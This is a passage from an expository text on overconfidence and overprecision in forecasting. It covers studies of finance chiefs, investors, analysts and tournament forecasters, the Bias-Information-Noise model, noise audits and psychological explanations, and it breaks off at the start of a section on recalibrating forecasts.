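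Ben-David and colleagues examined whether companies that already planned to expand hired bolder finance chiefs. They compared each company's investment in the two years before a new finance chief arrived with the two years after. Investment rose by an extra 0.7% of assets when the newcomer's ten-year ranges were one standard deviation narrower. But one-year ranges showed no such link, and neither measure predicted a change in debt. The comparison also can't rule out that a company chose a bold finance chief because it was about to invest, and Ben-David and colleagues say they can't establish causation.

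*Managerial Miscalibration* measures differences in corporate policy, and more investment or debt is not necessarily a loss. A company that had been too timid might gain from both. Establishing a loss would require evidence that the extra projects did badly.

### Analysts' decimals and investors' trades

Stock analysts rarely give ranges, so research on their overprecision has to rely on indirect signs, such as the number of decimal places in a forecast. Among nearly 390,000 forecasts of American companies' annual earnings per share between 1986 and 2015, about 5% had more decimal places than was usual for the company. These forecasts were less accurate than other analysts' forecasts for the same company, even with the extra digits rounded off. Analysts with two years' experience made them more than five times as often as those with 23 years. Share prices reacted less to them, but part of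 this difference appeared only over the following weeks, which suggests that some investors at first took them too seriously. Extra decimal places are weak evidence of certainty, though, because an analyst may have copied them from a spreadsheet without believing the last digit.

For investors, the losses themselves are well documented. Odean, in *Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (1999), examined accounts at a discount broker and found that the shares customers bought earned about 3.3 percentage points less over the next year than the shares they sold. Even if trading had been free, the customers would have earned more by keeping the shares they had. Barber and Odean, in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), studied 66,465 households between 1991 and 1996. Those that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%.

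The link to overconfidence is much less secure, because neither study measured how sure the investors were. In *Boys Will Be Boys* (2001), Barber and Odean used sex as a stand-in for overconfidence, citing psychological research that found men more overconfident than women about subjects such as finance. Men traded 45% more than women, and trading reduced their returns by 2.65 percentage points a year, compared with 1.72 for women. But men and women may differ in other ways that affect trading, such as how much they enjoy it. Grinblatt and Keloharju (2009) found that Finnish investors with more speeding tickets traded more, so some people probably trade for excitement.

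Glaser and Weber (2007) asked investors at an online broker for ranges and compared the answers with their trading records. Investors who gave narrower ranges didn't trade more, but those who thought they were better than other investors did trade more. This suggests that overplacement, rather than overprecision, explains the extra trading. General ranges may be the wrong test, because in theory investors trade too much when they overrate their information about particular shares, and they could do that while giving sensible ranges for other things. Still, attributing trading losses to overprecision assumes a link that didn't appear in the most direct test.

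### Losses calculated from models

Economists estimate the losses from managers' mistaken beliefs by simulating an economy. They give the simulated managers the errors measured in surveys and compare their results with those of simulated managers who don't make these errors. The losses in these studies are therefore simulated rather than measured.

Barrero (2022), in *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs*, used a confidential survey of American executives run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The executives' forecasts of sales growth weren't too optimistic on average, but the executives were far too certain of them. According to Barrero's 2019 draft, their stated probabilities implied that the forecasts would miss by about 4 percentage points on average, but they missed by about 18. The executives also overextrapolated, meaning they expected recent conditions to last longer than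 they did.

In Barrero's model, a manager with these beliefs hires after a good quarter, expecting a stable boom, then fires after a bad one, expecting a lasting slump. Hiring and firing both cost money, so the company wastes money on changes it soon has to reverse. In the draft, the loss is 2.1% of a typical company's value. Correcting only the manager's belief about how much conditions vary would recover 1.4%, and correcting only overextrapolation would recover 0.8%. The 1.4% figure is one of the few estimates of what overprecision alone costs a company. The published version gives a range of 2.1% to 6.8% for the two errors together, so the total depends a good deal on the assumptions.

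*A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts* (Ma, Ropele and colleagues, 2020) reports a much less alarming result for Italy, where managers made the opposite error and reacted too little to news about their own companies. In the model, companies invested 10% less than they should have after good news and 17% more than they should have after bad news. Yet correct forecasts would have raised company value by only 0.65%, because small departures from the best investment cost little, for the same reason that a slightly wrong stock order does. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that larger forecasting errors could do serious harm, and their model doesn't include decisions that could bankrupt a company. Barrero makes the same point about his own model and regards his estimates as conservative.

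Bloom and colleagues simulated 5,000 firms with the errors from their survey. The simulated firms held 16.5% more capital than firms with accurate beliefs and produced 4.7% more, but earned 14% less profit per unit of capital. Judging by these averages, total profit was about the same, because the firms earned the lower return on more capital. Bloom and colleagues call this overinvestment unprofitable, which seems too strong. But they also cite a separate calculation by the economist David Thesmar, who estimated that better forecasts could raise these firms' profits by about 11%, mostly by removing predictable errors.

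In the simulation, capital was also somewhat misallocated, meaning that it was less concentrated in the most productive firms. The correlation between productivity and capital fell by 2.6%. It fell by 3.2% when the firms had only the milder errors that economists had predicted, so misallocation doesn't simply increase with the size of the errors. The simulation doesn't show the losses from overprecision alone, because it combines overprecision with optimism and outdated information. It also represents overprecision as a belief that current conditions will last longer than they do, which Barrero treats as a different error.

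### Whether overconfidence can pay

Some researchers doubt that overconfidence is always a mistake. Bloom and colleagues found that larger firms in their sample were no less optimistic than smaller ones, and suggest that optimistic owners may work harder or invest more in the business. An owner who expected failure might give up on a firm that effort would have saved. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that overconfident managers innovate more successfully on a given research budget.

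These arguments mostly concern overestimation. Studies of "overconfident" chief executives often infer overconfidence from how many of their own company's shares or options they hold, which indicates optimism rather than narrow forecast ranges. Expecting excellent sales might motivate a manager, but it is harder to see why she would work more because she expected sales of 9,000 to 11,000 units instead of 4,000 to 16,000. Even if optimism motivates people, she can set an ambitious sales target for her staff and order inventory based on a calibrated forecast. The effect of rewards on owners' optimism suggests that people can do this when the forecast matters enough.

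Overprecision could still help by offsetting too much caution. Suppose a project has an expected gain of £100,000 with a standard deviation of £300,000, and a manager accepts projects only if the expected gain is at least half the standard deviation. She rejects this one because the expected gain would have to be £150,000. If she wrongly believes the standard deviation is £150,000, she needs only £75,000 and accepts. Shareholders with money in many companies would usually want her to accept, because they can absorb a loss on one project. Goel and Thakor (2008) made a similar argument with a model in which a cautious chief executive's overconfidence raises the company's value up to a point and then lowers it.

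Overprecision helps her only if her caution is a mistake. If the project would risk her own life savings, turning it down may be sensible, and overprecision leads her to take a gamble she would have refused if she had understood it. The two errors also have to be about the same size, and they would probably match only by chance. A company that finds its managers too timid can instead lower the hurdle for new projects, which leaves their forecasts accurate for every other use.

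Competition may be another exception. *Overconfident Competing Newsvendors* shows that overprecision always lowers the expected profit of a seller who doesn't compete on having stock available, but can benefit sellers who do. Two rival shops may each hold extra stock to serve customers who find the other sold out, and together they hold too much. When the profit margin is high, overprecision makes both order less, which can raise both shops' profits. This result is theoretical and depends on the rival also being overprecise, which a shop can't assume when it decides how far to trust its own forecast.

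Another objection is that survey answers may not be honest forecasts, because executives might report targets or say what they think investors want to hear. Confidential answers reduce that risk, and Barrero found similar overprecision in public and private companies, and in companies run by major shareholders and those run by outsiders. If executives were exaggerating their certainty to impress owners, those who were major owners themselves should have done it less. Private knowledge also does little to justify the finance chiefs' narrow ranges, because running one company reveals little about where the whole stock market will be in a year.

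## Separating noise from bias and missing information

A forecaster with a poor record may err consistently in one direction (bias), read the evidence inconsistently (noise) or lack important facts. An organisation can correct bias by adjusting every forecast and reduce noise by averaging several forecasters' estimates, but only better research will supply missing facts.

The calibration table can help tell these faults apart. Bias and overconfidence produce the different patterns described earlier, but *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) shows that noise can also produce the overconfident pattern. Missing information leaves the table accurate but keeps the forecasts close to the overall frequency. Most poor records have more than one fault, so the patterns overlap and separating them requires a statistical model.

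### How the Bias, Information, Noise model works

In the model that Satopää and colleagues published in 2021, an event happens if a hidden number is above zero. This number is the sum of everything, past and future, that makes the event more or less likely. Across many events, it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its average depends on how common the events are. The average is 0 if they happen half the time and about −0.9 if they happen 19% of the time.

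The forecaster never sees the hidden number. She sees some of the evidence, perhaps mixed with irrelevant facts, and forms a reading on the same scale. The model defines three components:

- **Bias** is the average reading minus the average hidden number.
- **Information** is the covariance between the reading and the hidden number, a measure of how far they move together. It runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing relevant to 1 for someone who knows everything.
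- **Noise** is the variance of the reading minus that covariance. It has no upper limit.

She then turns her reading into a probability:

**stated probability = Φ(reading / √(1 − information))**

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The square root is the standard deviation of what she doesn't know about the hidden number.

The paper illustrates the components with coin tosses. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25%. If she learns the first result, she should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her forecasts vary, but the variation is correlated with the outcome, so it is information. If she learns the first result but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 0% after tails and 60% after heads. Her forecasts will then average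 30% instead of 25%, so they are biased.

To add noise, the researcher tells her the results of two tosses, only one of which counts, and she thinks both do. She says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Her forecasts still average 25%, so she has no bias. Their variance is 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625, the same as for someone who saw just the relevant toss. The remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise, and it makes her badly overconfident. The two tosses that count are both heads only half the time when she says 100%, and one time in six when she says 0%. Her Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.19 she would get by always saying 25%.

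### Why noise becomes overconfidence

Forecasters in the model neglect their own noise and bias, so the formula for their stated probability allows for missing information but not for errors in how they interpret the information they have.

Suppose that events happen half the time and that a forecaster has information of 0.3 and no bias. The table shows what she says when her reading is one standard deviation above average, what she would be justified in saying, and her expected Brier score over all her forecasts:

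| Noise | Stated probability | Justified probability | Brier score as stated | Brier score after perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 74% | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 0.15 | 79% | 69% | 0.224 | 0.218 |
| 0.3 | 82% | 66% | 0.242 | 0.226 |

As noise increases, the probability she states rises while the one she can justify falls. At a noise level of 0.3, her score is barely better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Recalibrating her forecasts would improve her score to 0.226, and removing the noise would improve it to 0.202. Recalibration makes her probabilities match the observed frequencies but leaves her readings as erratic as before, so she still can't tell likely events from unlikely ones as well as her evidence allows.

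### Training, teams and selection in the forecasting tournament

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 2011 to 2015. They used yes-or-no questions that were open for no more than 180 days, and worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Their main analysis took each person's forecast 30 days before the question was settled. It compared three ways of improving forecasts:

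- **Training:** a tutorial on probability advised forecasters to look at comparable cases, average several estimates and watch for biases, including overconfidence.
- **Teams:** forecasters could debate one another's predictions online, but each still made her own.
- **Selection:** after each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams together.

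The project assigned people to training and teams at random, but superforecasters had to earn their place. The table shows how much of the improvement the model attributes to each component, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected Brier score:

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Training, for teams | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
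| Teams, for untrained people | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Teams, for trained people | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every improvement. This was a surprise because the training was meant to reduce biases and the teams were meant partly to pool what their members knew. The authors suggest that superforecasters owe their accuracy more to discipline than to unusually sharp readings of the news. On the model's scale, noise fell from 1.02 for untrained individuals to 0.28 for superforecasters, while information rose from 0.32 to 0.60.

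The evidence for reduced bias is weaker than it appears in the table. The model gives a probability of at least 99% that teams reduced bias, but the probability of reduced bias is only 73% and 90% in the two comparisons involving superforecasters. The model also accounts for only part of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals. Its three components add up to a 47% improvement, but the superforecasters' actual Brier score was less than half that of untrained individuals (0.08 versus 0.19).

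Dividing an improvement between components requires a convention, because the value of fixing one fault depends on whether the others remain. For example, a forecaster who says 0% or 100% at random scores 0.5. Giving her perfect information first achieves nothing, because noise still determines her forecasts. If she gets rid of the noise first, she will always say 50% and score 0.25, and perfect information will then take her to 0. One convention is to average over every possible order, which here credits noise reduction with 0.375 and information with 0.125. A manager who can apply only one remedy should care more about what each would achieve on its own than about these averages.

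Both bias and noise can raise the average forecast for an unlikely event, so they are hard to tell apart without a model of this kind. Among untrained individuals, the estimates imply an average forecast of about 38% for changes that happened only 19% of the time. A tendency to expect too much change explains only part of that gap. If this bias disappeared and the noise remained, the average forecast would still be about 26%, because random error has more room to push a low probability up than down.

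About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams because they pushed their probabilities of change too close to zero. The authors suspect that they were competing to come first, since lowering a forecast from 5% to 0.5% earns a slightly better score on nearly every question. If so, changing the incentives would help more than teaching forecasters about probability.

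Forecasting records with the same score can have different faults. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a language model to forecast news events, rewarding each copy according to a different scoring rule. The copy trained on the Brier score and the copy trained on a logarithmic score had almost identical Brier scores, about 0.165. Compared with the untrained model, the Brier-trained copy had gained 3.7% from information and 0.4% from less noise, while the log-trained copy had gained 1.3% from information and 2.6% from less noise.

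These splits are estimates from a model, but Turtel and colleagues also asked every question five times, which gives a more direct check. Using the median of the five answers improved the first copy's score by 2.3% and the second's by 1.6%, as expected if the second had less noise.

### What the model has to assume

The bell-curve assumption seems fairly harmless. When Satopää and colleagues simulated data with more extreme values than a bell curve allows, the model still recovered the true components reasonably well. They also ran a small test in which people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game. Some participants got more rounds to study, others saw moves altered at random, and a third group saw moves altered in one direction. The model identified the right component each time.

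The model also treats the forecasters in a group as interchangeable, so its estimates are group averages that don't show any one member's bias or noise. If half of a group always leaned high and half always leaned low, the group would appear unbiased but noisy. But each person's lean would be predictable, and telling her about it might be enough to correct it.

A group's record also has to be fairly long. In simulations with 100 questions, the typical error in estimating a component was always below 0.14 and mostly well below 0.05. The tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions. Analysts with a record of that length can fit the model with Satopää, Salikhov and Moreno's free software package, *Bayesian BIN (Bias, Information, Noise) Model of Forecasting*.

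The assumption that forecasters are unaware of their noise matters most, because the components can't be separated without it. Suppose the forecaster with information of 0.3 and noise of 0.3 knew about her noise and fully allowed for it. She would say 66% instead of 82%, and her record would look exactly like that of a noise-free forecaster with information of 0.15. No amount of data on forecasts and outcomes could distinguish the two. The paper argues that people trying to get a good score will remove any noise they know about, so whatever remains must be noise they don't know about. That is reasonable, but a forecaster who allows for her noise by hedging still has it. The model will classify that noise as missing information, and her employer may pay for research when averaging would have helped more.

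The model can also misclassify bias as noise. Suppose a forecaster has information of 0.3 and no random error, so she always gives the same forecast for the same evidence. But she exaggerates, saying 69% when the evidence justifies 60% and 90% when it justifies 74%. If events happen half the time, the model fits her record perfectly with information of 0.50 and noise of 0.34, although the true values are 0.3 and zero. Averaging her forecasts with those of colleagues who exaggerate in the same way would not help, but recalibration would completely correct her exaggeration.

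Satopää and colleagues state that they count overconfidence as noise and reserve "bias" for a general lean towards yes or no. This choice affects how the tournament results should be interpreted. The training warned people against overconfidence. If it only persuaded them to stop exaggerating, the change would appear in the model as less noise, although most people would call it removing a bias.

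### Analysts' earnings forecasts by horizon

De Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, separated the same three components in stock analysts' forecasts by using a statistical forecast as a benchmark. They took the median analyst forecast of American companies' annual earnings per share and compared it with forecasts that machine-learning methods made from company accounts and share prices. The difference in accuracy has three parts:

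**analysts' mean squared error − statistical mean squared error = bias + noise − information advantage**

Bias here is any predictable misuse of the public data. To separate the other two, de Silva and Thesmar took the part of the analysts' forecasts that public data couldn't explain and checked how far it moved with the unexplained part of actual earnings. They counted the shared movement as the analysts' extra information and the rest as noise. The figures below are averages over seven statistical methods, as percentages of average squared earnings:

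| Years ahead | Information advantage | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 12.6% | 8.7% |

One year ahead, what analysts know outweighs their errors, and they forecast earnings more accurately than every statistical method they were compared with. Two and three years ahead, they are less accurate than all of these methods, including assuming that earnings will stay the same. Analysts tend to make three-year forecasts only for larger, more profitable companies, but bias and noise still rose with the horizon among companies that had forecasts for all three years.

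The 2021 figures suggest that analysts' information advantage is about as large three years ahead as one year ahead. In the version published in the Review of Financial Studies, de Silva and Thesmar (2024) report instead that this advantage shrinks rapidly. In both versions, they find that bias and noise grow with the forecast horizon, so investors have good reason to discount analysts' long-range forecasts. It is less clear whether better information would improve those forecasts.

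Bias is larger than noise in the analysts' forecasts, whereas noise reduced accuracy more than bias did in the tournament. This is partly because the two studies define bias differently. An analyst who always gives too much weight to last year's earnings is biased by de Silva and Thesmar's definition, even if her errors average zero. The median forecast also has less noise than a single analyst's because it combines several forecasts. For three-year forecasts, de Silva and Thesmar estimate that noise falls from 6.5% with one analyst to 3.2% with an unlimited number. The remaining noise is common to all analysts, so adding more of them can't remove it.

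This method can also count exaggeration as noise, because it assumes that analysts give their private information the right weight. When de Silva and Thesmar relaxed that assumption, they found that analysts overreacted to private information at long horizons, and that estimated noise rose less steeply with the forecast horizon.

### Noise audits

A noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases independently, needs neither a model nor any outcomes. Suppose three analysts forecast the sales of three products:

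| Product | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 180 | 200 | 220 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 290 | 310 | 300 |

The average squared difference between a forecast and the average forecast for that product is 133, so the noise, which is the square root, is about 11.5 units. The analysts' averages are 190, 200 and 210, and these differences account for 67 of the 133. Telling A and C how they compare with their colleagues might remove that half. The other 67 comes from disagreement about particular products and any day-to-day variation. To separate those two, the analysts would have to judge the same files again after forgetting their first answers. A real audit would also need more people and more cases, because three of each could easily give a misleading figure.

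An audit would distinguish random error from consistent exaggeration, a distinction the Bias, Information, Noise model doesn't make, because people who exaggerate in the same way give the same answers. But for that reason it can't detect the exaggeration itself, and it can't detect bias either. The table would look the same whether actual sales were 100, 200 and 300 or 150, 250 and 350. Three analysts who repeated last year's sales would agree perfectly, and the audit would not show whether their forecasts were accurate.

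Disagreement between forecasters is also harder to interpret outside an audit, because each has gathered her own evidence. One may know something the others don't, and Satopää and colleagues warn that simple averaging then loses some of that knowledge. Very large disagreements are still a sign of noise. If one forecaster regularly says 1% when another says 99%, they can't both be reading sound evidence correctly.

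If auditors also collect ranges, they can sometimes prove overconfidence before any outcome is known. Suppose two analysts give 90% ranges for the sales of many products, and their ranges don't overlap on half of the products. At least one analyst must be wrong about each of those products, so their average hit rate can't be higher than 75%.

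## Why forecasters are too sure

The Bias, Information, Noise model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own noise, but it doesn't explain why. Psychologists and economists have proposed several causes. Forecasters may find evidence more convincing than they should, recall only a few cases, or trust their private information too much. They may also gain from sounding certain, or rarely find out that they were wrong. More than one of these causes may apply, but they imply different remedies.

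### The illusion of validity

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, argue that people predict whichever outcome best matches the evidence. After an outstanding interview, for example, they predict an outstanding employee, no matter how poorly interviews predict performance. The less reliable the evidence is, the closer their prediction should be to the average.

In one experiment, three groups predicted the grades of ten hypothetical students from the same set of scores. The researchers told the first group that the scores were class rankings by grades, so its members only had to convert one scale into another. They told the second group that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which a person's result could vary a lot with sleep and mood. The second group's predictions should have varied much less, but their standard deviation was 0.87 grade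 points, against 0.91 in the first. The third group believed the scores measured sense of humour and predicted more cautiously, with a standard deviation of 0.69. People evidently discounted evidence that seemed irrelevant, but not evidence that seemed relevant and was unreliable.

Consistent evidence also makes people more confident than it should. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to predict grades from two pairs of tests, and told them that all four tests were equally good predictors. The tests in one pair were highly correlated, and those in the other were uncorrelated. Participants were more confident when using the correlated pair, although the uncorrelated pair allows better predictions. If each test has a correlation of 0.5 with grades, two uncorrelated tests together explain 50% of the variance in grades. Two tests with a correlation of 0.8 between them explain only 28%, because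 the second test mostly repeats information from the first.

Kahneman and Tversky call this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity and say it often persists even when people know facts that should reduce it. Israeli army officers who assessed candidates for officer training knew that their predictions correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with later grades. With a correlation of 0.3, their predictions should have varied about 30% as much as the grades. Instead, they varied about as much as the grades, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

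People don't ignore reliability completely, though. In another experiment, participants read short descriptions of schoolboys and guessed what each later studied. Those told that such guesses are right 55% of the time were 70% confident on average, while those told 27% were 56% confident. Confidence was 14 points lower in the second group, but it should have been 28 points lower.

### A few remembered cases

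Forecasters could also become overconfident through naive sampling, even if they don't find any story too convincing. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) proposes that people recall a few similar cases, describe them accurately, and wrongly assume that the rest look the same. *A Behavioral Model of Forecasting* (Tong and Feiler, 2017) turns this idea into a mathematical model and cites research suggesting that people consider about two to five cases when a problem is complex.

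Suppose a planner recalls four similar products that sold 880, 960, 1,040 and 1,120 units. Their average is 1,000 and their standard deviation is 89. If she assumes that sales of all such products follow a bell curve with this average and standard deviation, her 90% range for a new product is 853 to 1,147.

This range is too narrow for two reasons. First, a small sample usually shows less spread than the population it comes from, because its spread is measured around its own average. With four cases from a bell curve, the sample shows less spread about 74% of the time. Second, the average of the four cases is only an estimate. A statistician who knew nothing else about the product would allow for both problems and give a range of 728 to 1,272. If the planner forecasts many products this way, her 90% ranges will contain actual sales only about 71% of the time.

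Tong and Feiler's formulas give the size of the error for any number of recalled cases *n*:

**squared error she expects / squared error she should expect = (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)**

Both quantities are averages over many forecasts. The ratio is 60% when people recall four cases and 90% when they recall nineteen, so naive sampling does serious harm only when they recall very few.

The theory predicts that people will be less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one. Someone judging the range 853 to 1,147 can recall a few cases and count how many fall inside it. That proportion is right on average, even in a small sample. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) asked 20 people to produce ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries. Another 20 people judged how likely each range was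 to contain the true figure. As predicted, the second group was less overconfident.

It probably matters that they were judging somebody else's ranges. If the planner checked her own range against the four products she had already recalled, all four would fall inside it. The experiment also doesn't rule out random error as a cause of the difference. That explanation overlaps with the small-sample one, because relying on a small sample is itself a source of random error.

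People who estimate a probability from a few recalled cases can also be right on average but dangerously wrong individually. Tong and Feiler consider a disaster with a 1% chance of happening. If people each recall five random cases, about 95% will recall no disaster and treat the chance as zero. Most of the others will recall one and put the chance at 20%.

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found more direct evidence that people rely on small samples in four experiments on how people estimate unknown values. Participants sometimes gave values that they knew, when asked, to be the least likely. Recalling only a few examples can produce such estimates, which would be strange if participants had consulted everything they knew. For example, someone who knows that a chain's shops are either tiny or huge might recall two of each and guess a size in between, which almost none of the shops has.

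Tong and Feiler's model also predicts that people will be underconfident about long periods. Suppose weekly sales vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 units, and a planner recalls four weeks and scales them up to a year. She treats a single week's ups and downs as if they would last all year, so she expects an error of about 450 units, when her actual error will typically be about 270. An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky supports the prediction, because people expected the share of successes to vary about as much in 1,000 random draws as in ten. The finance chiefs' one-year ranges for the stock market were much too narrow, which seems to contradict it, though the chiefs may have been recalling whole years rather than scaling up from shorter periods.

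### Too much weight on private information

Economists have looked for overconfidence in how professional forecasters revise their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects inflation of 2%, and then her own analysis gives 4%. The two figures have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, so she should move to 3%. But if she thinks the errors in her analysis are half their true size, she gives it 80% of the weight and moves to 3.6%. In such cases inflation will average 3%, so after raising her forecast by 1.6 points, she will be 0.6 points too high on average.

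The standard test fits a line through many such revisions:

**actual value − new forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast)**

A forecaster who uses her information well has a *b* of zero. She knows how far she has revised her forecast, so if her large revisions tended to be too large, she could make them smaller. *b* is negative if she revises too far and positive if she doesn't revise far enough. In the example, it is about −0.38. The same mistake makes her overprecise. She believes her new forecast has a typical error of 0.45 points when it is 0.82, so her 90% ranges contain actual inflation only 63% of the time.

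*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, and *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, by Broer and Kohlhas, applied the test independently. Both found that individual forecasters typically revise too far, although the average of their forecasts doesn't move far enough. These results are compatible because each forecaster should discount her own noisy information, but much of the noise cancels out in the average, so the average should move further than any one forecaster should.

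Bordalo and colleagues explain individual forecasters' overreaction with "diagnostic expectations", the idea that people exaggerate the chance of whatever the latest news has made more likely. Broer and Kohlhas object that this implies overreaction to all news, but they found that forecasters overreact to some public information and underreact to other public information. Broer and Kohlhas argue instead that forecasters overrate their own information, both in absolute terms and compared with other people's.

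In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) separated public news from forecasters' other information. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters predict American economic data every quarter. The questionnaire shows the latest official figures beside the answer spaces, so participants almost certainly see them. Participants had also forecast those figures a quarter earlier, so the researchers could calculate how much each figure surprised each person.

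Adam and colleagues worked out how much of each forecast revision came from surprises in 14 economic variables and from the forecaster's previous forecast. They treated the remainder as mostly private information. Forecasters overreacted to this remainder for most variables and horizons, and mostly underreacted to the public data. They also stayed too close to their previous forecasts for every variable. Overrating private information can explain this too, because the previous forecast contains private information from earlier quarters.

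Adam and colleagues fitted a model of this process and found that forecasters act as though the standard deviation of the noise in their private information were between a fifth and a half of its true value. A further check supports their interpretation. Forecasters' errors would have fallen substantially if they had replaced the remainder in their own revisions with its average across all participants, and would have grown if they had kept only the part unique to them.

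Official figures can't capture all public news, so some of the remainder may come from forecasters interpreting the same news differently. These differences would still be noise that forecasters overlook. The estimated size of the mistake is less certain because it depends on the model, which predicts stronger overreaction by individuals than the data show.

The professionals' attachment to their previous forecasts seems to conflict with the idea that people neglect what they knew before. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that 30 of 100 men were engineers and the rest lawyers, and told another group that 70 were engineers. After reading the same short descriptions, the first group put the probability that a man was an engineer at 50% on average, and the second at 55%. If a description justifies 50% for the first group, the second group should say 84%. These participants gave too little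 weight to background knowledge, while the professionals gave too much to their previous forecasts. The two findings may be compatible because a previous forecast is a forecaster's own work, whereas the experimenter supplied the number of engineers. In both cases, people gave too much weight to their own reading of the evidence.

### Motives and missing feedback

Forecasters may benefit from sounding certain. Because listeners tend to prefer confident advisers, an analyst who admits how little she knows may lose clients to one who doesn't. A forecaster who wants attention may also exaggerate whatever sets her apart from her colleagues.

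Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that company analysts give too much weight to their private information on average, especially when their forecasts are more favourable than the consensus. When their forecasts are less favourable, they overweight private information less and may even underweight it. The distortion also grows when analysts have more to gain from it or less to lose. Analysts who only failed to see the noise in their own information would overrate good and bad news alike, so these findings are good evidence that motives matter. However, the pattern may reflect a preference for optimism as much as one for certainty.

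Motives are a weaker explanation for the results of the economists' survey, because it publishes individual answers anonymously. Broer and Kohlhas also show that several leading models of strategic forecasting predict that forecasters will use public information well, but the survey's forecasts don't show this. Adam and colleagues leave open whether forecasters overrate their private information or want to stand out.

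A person who wants to think well of herself might also remember her successes better than her failures. If 70 of her 100 forecasts were right and she forgets half of the 30 misses, her remembered success rate is 82%. To believe that she is right 90% of the time, she would have to forget about 22 of the 30. Selective memory could account for moderate overconfidence, but a severely overconfident forecaster would have to forget most of her misses.

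Even a forecaster with a perfect memory may get little feedback. Someone who makes three-year forecasts waits three years for each result, and a vague forecast may never be clearly wrong. A firm also never sees how the products it rejected would have sold.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from clear outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky describe flight instructors who noticed that pilots usually did worse after being praised for an excellent manoeuvre, and concluded that praise was harmful. An unusually good manoeuvre is partly luck, so the next one is likely to be worse whatever the instructor says. When the researchers described the case to graduate students in psychology, none suggested this explanation. A forecaster who makes an extreme prediction and then sees an ordinary result can also find a special cause for that result, and remain just as certain next time.

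### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations imply different effects of more data, pay and feedback on overconfidence:

| Explanation | More data | Pay for accuracy | Prompt, clear feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of validity | Can increase it, if the data fit the story | Little effect | Little effect |
| Naive sampling | Little effect unless people recall more cases at once | Little effect unless people recall more cases at once | Little effect on ranges |
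| Overrated private information | Little effect if the data are private | Depends on why people overrate it | Reduces it if people learn how noisy their information is |
| Motives | Little effect | Reduces it | Reduces it if other people see the record |
| Missing feedback | Little effect without outcomes | Little effect | Reduces it |

The most direct test of whether more data improves calibration favours naive sampling. In *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2004), participants learned the incomes of 136 fictional companies, with feedback. One group went through the list twice and the other four times. The extra training improved people's best estimates but not the calibration of their ranges. A model in which people recall five cases fitted both groups best, as expected if memory were the limit. But the model didn't explain why the groups' ranges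 differed in width. With only 13 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in calibration.

Extra information raised the confidence of Oskamp's clinicians much more than their accuracy, which fits the illusion of validity. The dashboard in the firm trials reduced overprecision a little, but owners consulted a written record rather than their memories, so this result isn't evidence against naive sampling.

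Paying people for accuracy has helped less than we would expect if motivation alone explained their overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky promised participants in the engineers experiment a bonus for accurate probabilities, but the participants still largely ignored the number of engineers. Everyone had the same offer, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus helped a little. Overprecision also persisted when Mannes and Moore offered lottery tickets in their temperature experiments and when the firm trials offered cash prizes, although the cash prizes rewarded only the central forecast. None of these studies removed the professional rewards that Jiang and Chen think influence analysts.

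The results on feedback are mixed. Finance chiefs widened their ranges after a miss, which is hard to explain if overconfidence is an illusion that experience can't correct. But Mannes and Moore's participants corrected their overconfidence only when the feedback exaggerated their errors. Ordinary feedback may be too weak because a single miss is easy to dismiss as bad luck. The finance chiefs had clearer feedback than most forecasters get, because they answered the same question repeatedly and could compare their range with one unambiguous number.

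## Correcting forecasts before acting on them

Someone who has to act on overconfident forecasts can often correct them without knowing what caused the overconfidence. They can recalibrate the forecasts using only the forecaster's record, or average them with those of other forecasters. Asking better questions requires the forecaster's cooperation, and training the forecaster takes the longest.

### Recalibrating from the record

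To recalibrate a forecast, convert the stated probability to log-odds, multiply by the slope *b* fitted to the forecaster's past forecasts, and convert back:

**corrected log-odds = *b* × log-odds of the stated probability**

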